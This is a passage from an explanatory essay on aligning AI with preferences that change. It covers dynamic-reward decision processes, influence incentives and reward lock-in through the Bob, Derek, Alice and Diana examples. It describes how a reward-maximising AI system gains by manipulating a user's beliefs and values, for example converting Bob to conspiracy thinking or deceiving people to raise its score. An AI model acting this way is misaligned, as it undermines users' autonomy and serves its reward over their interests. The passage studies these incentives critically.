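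This looks more like value change than the basic-income result does, but a stated intention can rise for other reasons. People may have found talking to an AI more pleasant than they expected. They may also have changed their minds about what they were talking to. The warm versions raised belief that AI systems are really conscious by 4.9 points, and someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings might return out of ordinary kindness.

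The choice of measure would also affect what a reward learner infers. A learner trained on ratings would infer that warmth was losing its appeal, while one trained on intentions would infer that companionship had become more valuable.

### A decision process with several reward functions

The standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

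- $S$, the situations that can arise;
- $\Theta$, the "cognitive states" the person can be in;
- $A$, the machine's possible actions;
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the machine's action;
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, a reward function for each cognitive state $\theta$.

The machine's action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Any of the person's reward functions can also score any event, including events that happen while the person holds a different one. For example, a sober person can have firm views about how others should treat them when drunk.

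Sometimes one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, and then it doesn't matter which one the machine uses. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide whose evaluation counts.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories but would if an AI system showed him some. In each round the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob's two reward functions disagree about what it should do:

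| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original reward function | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's reward function as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Each function applies to both versions of Bob. The original Bob doesn't want the content even if he becomes a believer, and the believer wants it even if he stops believing.

### Why the machine gains by changing Bob

It seems natural to score each round by what Bob thinks at the time. The first exposure then costs 100, because the original Bob hates it, and every later one earns 100. Over $H$ rounds, constant exposure earns $100H - 200$, while leaving Bob alone earns $10H$. Exposure is ahead from the third round. Over ten rounds, the totals depend heavily on who does the scoring:

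| Policy for ten rounds | Scored by Bob at each moment | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always show conspiracies | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Converting Bob is the policy with the highest total reward, so nobody has to give the system that aim. Carroll and colleagues call this an *influence incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. They prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions, where the system can permanently switch the person from one to the other. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch if the long-run average reward afterward is higher than the best available without it.

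Planning only one or two rounds ahead would protect Bob, but it can create other bad incentives. A clickbait headline gets an immediate click but makes readers trust the site less later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

A developer could also learn Bob's reward function once and keep it fixed, so that the machine cannot increase its reward by changing his later evaluations. This works if the developer collects Bob's feedback before he starts believing in conspiracies. If he already believes in them, the best policy under the learned reward function is to keep showing them to him and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. New feedback may not end it, because if the machine has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

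A machine that keeps optimizing someone's initial reward function can also cause that person to stop valuing what it rewards. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him in that life, even though he is now miserable.

Lock-in could also affect whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses simulated populations to argue that assistants which hold people firmly to their past preferences become less suitable as circumstances and norms change.

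### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which evaluations count:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one round |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in; makes Derek a poet |
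| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Makes Derek a poet; gives no weight to improvements that need the machine's help |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait; less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it; can still push the person away from it |
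| Unambiguous improvement | Every reward function the person could have must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of these rules either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. The weaknesses are still serious because existing systems resemble several of the rules. They argue that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over time comes close to real-time reward. Standard training from human feedback resembles final reward if a "step" is one word fragment, or myopic reward if it is a whole reply. These matches rely on simplifying assumptions about how people give feedback.

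The last rule in the table, ParetoUD, does sometimes permit useful influence. In another example, Taylor is stuck in life and could become either a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor prefers both careers to staying stuck, so the machine is allowed to help. The rule doesn't say which career to encourage, and in Bob's case it permits no influence.

A better formula computed from the same numbers would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but welcomes once energised. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the machine to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the rewards and probabilities must treat them alike. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that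 once a model includes preference change, the right behaviour is undetermined until somebody decides which changes count as improvements.

### When a changed reward function is only a changed belief

Carroll and colleagues define the parameter $\theta$ as anything in a person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A change in $\theta$ may therefore be either a change in values or adaptation, and the formalism alone doesn't distinguish them.

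They informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if a developer applied it to the person now. Anything the method fails to model will then appear as a change in the reward function. The warehouse worker, for example, had learned to expect the motor's help, but a decision process built on the static learner's estimates would treat this one worker as two who valued speed differently. A developer might then start weighing the claims of one against the other.

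Bob's case may be similar. Perhaps he always wanted to know who really runs the world, and the system gave him false beliefs about it. If so, he is mistaken by standards he still holds, and the remedy is better evidence. The learner doesn't have to choose between Bob as he was before and Bob as he is now.

Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward, but point out that separating the two takes more than better modelling. If the developer puts beliefs in a separate part of the model but still scores events by what the person believes, the machine can raise its score by deceiving the person. The developer could instead score events by what the person would think if their beliefs were correct. That is a sensible choice about whose judgement counts, but the developer has to make it before learning begins.

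### Overriding a change of mind or endorsing an artefact

A developer can make two opposite mistakes. One is to treat a real change of mind as noise or a passing effect of the machine, and keep serving values the person has left behind. The other is to accept a preference the machine produced as the person's own. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, addresses both by requiring that AI systems neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change.

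The second error has two forms. In the first, the person has only adapted to the machine, and the learner mistakes this for a change in values. The tests described earlier can help detect this mistake. In the second, the machine really has changed what the person values. The tests are much less useful here, because the person sincerely prefers the new thing and will choose it in every setting.

How the change came about then seems to matter, especially whether the person knew what was happening and could have stopped it. The size of the change is a poor guide. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert campaign barely moved anyone, but it is more objectionable than the open conversation. The conversation moved people about ten times as far, but they could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and could argue back.

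For the simpler doubt, whether values changed at all, the developer can weigh the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose an assisted car's records suggest that its owner now cares less about safety. If the owner really has changed, keeping the old safety margins costs 1 in annoyance and lost time. If the owner has only come to trust the car too much, smaller margins cost 4 in added danger. With probability $p$ that the change is real, the car should switch only if

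$$p \times 1 > (1-p) \times 4$$

which means that $p$ must be above 80%. If the question is whether to fetch a cup or a biscuit, both mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, so the robot may as well bring what the person asks for. The calculation has a limit, though. Once the owner's values really have changed, the old and new values may disagree about how bad each mistake is, and the developer is back to choosing between them.

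### Current, earlier or reflective preferences

Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger.

An assistant should arguably defer to Alice's current preference because she has to live with the result. People are entitled to change their minds, and an assistant that holds them to old instructions doesn't treat them as adults. Her current preference is also the easiest to learn, because she has just stated it. But if an assistant built to satisfy users always defers to their current preferences, it has an incentive to soothe Alice's worries about her health until she stops caring what she eats. She would then be content with a change that would have horrified her beforehand.

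One reason to follow Alice's earlier preference is that she foresaw this moment and asked for help with it. People often can't keep to plans they agree are good for them, so they recruit friends or set up penalties to hold them to it. An assistant could do the same job very reliably. If the developer recorded the preference before the machine went into use, the machine also hadn't yet influenced it. But following the earlier preference could lock Alice into it after she has recovered, learned that her diet made no difference, or decided that she'd rather enjoy her food. An earlier preference isn't necessarily wiser, either. Someone who starts using a therapy chatbot may endorse the habits of thought that make them unhappy.

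A third option is to defer to what Alice would want on reflection, if she were calm and well informed. This would deal with both the false beliefs and the momentary craving, and it could justify nudging Diana while leaving Bob alone. Philosophers have developed the idea as ideal observer theory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for AI called coherent extrapolated volition. But nobody has ever been in this ideal state, so a learner can't collect feedback from it and has to guess. Alice can't easily correct the guess, because her objections come from the same imperfect judgment that the method was meant to improve on.

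The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a compromise in which a person making a decision takes a weighted average of what their different selves want. Applied to Bob, it depends heavily on how strongly each self feels. If the original Bob gets weight $w$ and the believer gets $1-w$, doing nothing wins only if

$$10w - 100(1-w) > -100w + 100(1-w)$$

so $w$ must be above about 0.65. With equal weights, the system should convert him, just because the believer's numbers are larger. It's doubtful that numbers from two such different states of mind are on the same scale, and a rule that rewards intensity will favour whatever makes people fanatical.

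Another approach is to look for agreement between a person's earlier and later selves. Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgement. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing the person's judgement, and proposed that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this requirement to everything a machine does over time, and to every reward function the person could reach.

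For a machine that can change its users, requiring a person's approval both before and after a change seems the best of these defaults. It rules out converting Bob but allows a language tutor or a therapist's chatbot to do what people came for. It will sometimes block a change that the person would later have been grateful for, and it doesn't settle what to do when the earlier and later selves disagree, as Alice's do.

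Alice could settle some of this in advance by telling the assistant how she is allowed to change her mind. She might ask it to wait a day before dropping the rule, or to drop it only if her doctor agrees. Carroll and colleagues' formalism can't directly express such wishes, because its reward functions score what the machine does and not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest adding a way to express them. A reward learner would then have to learn what people value now and how they want those values to change.
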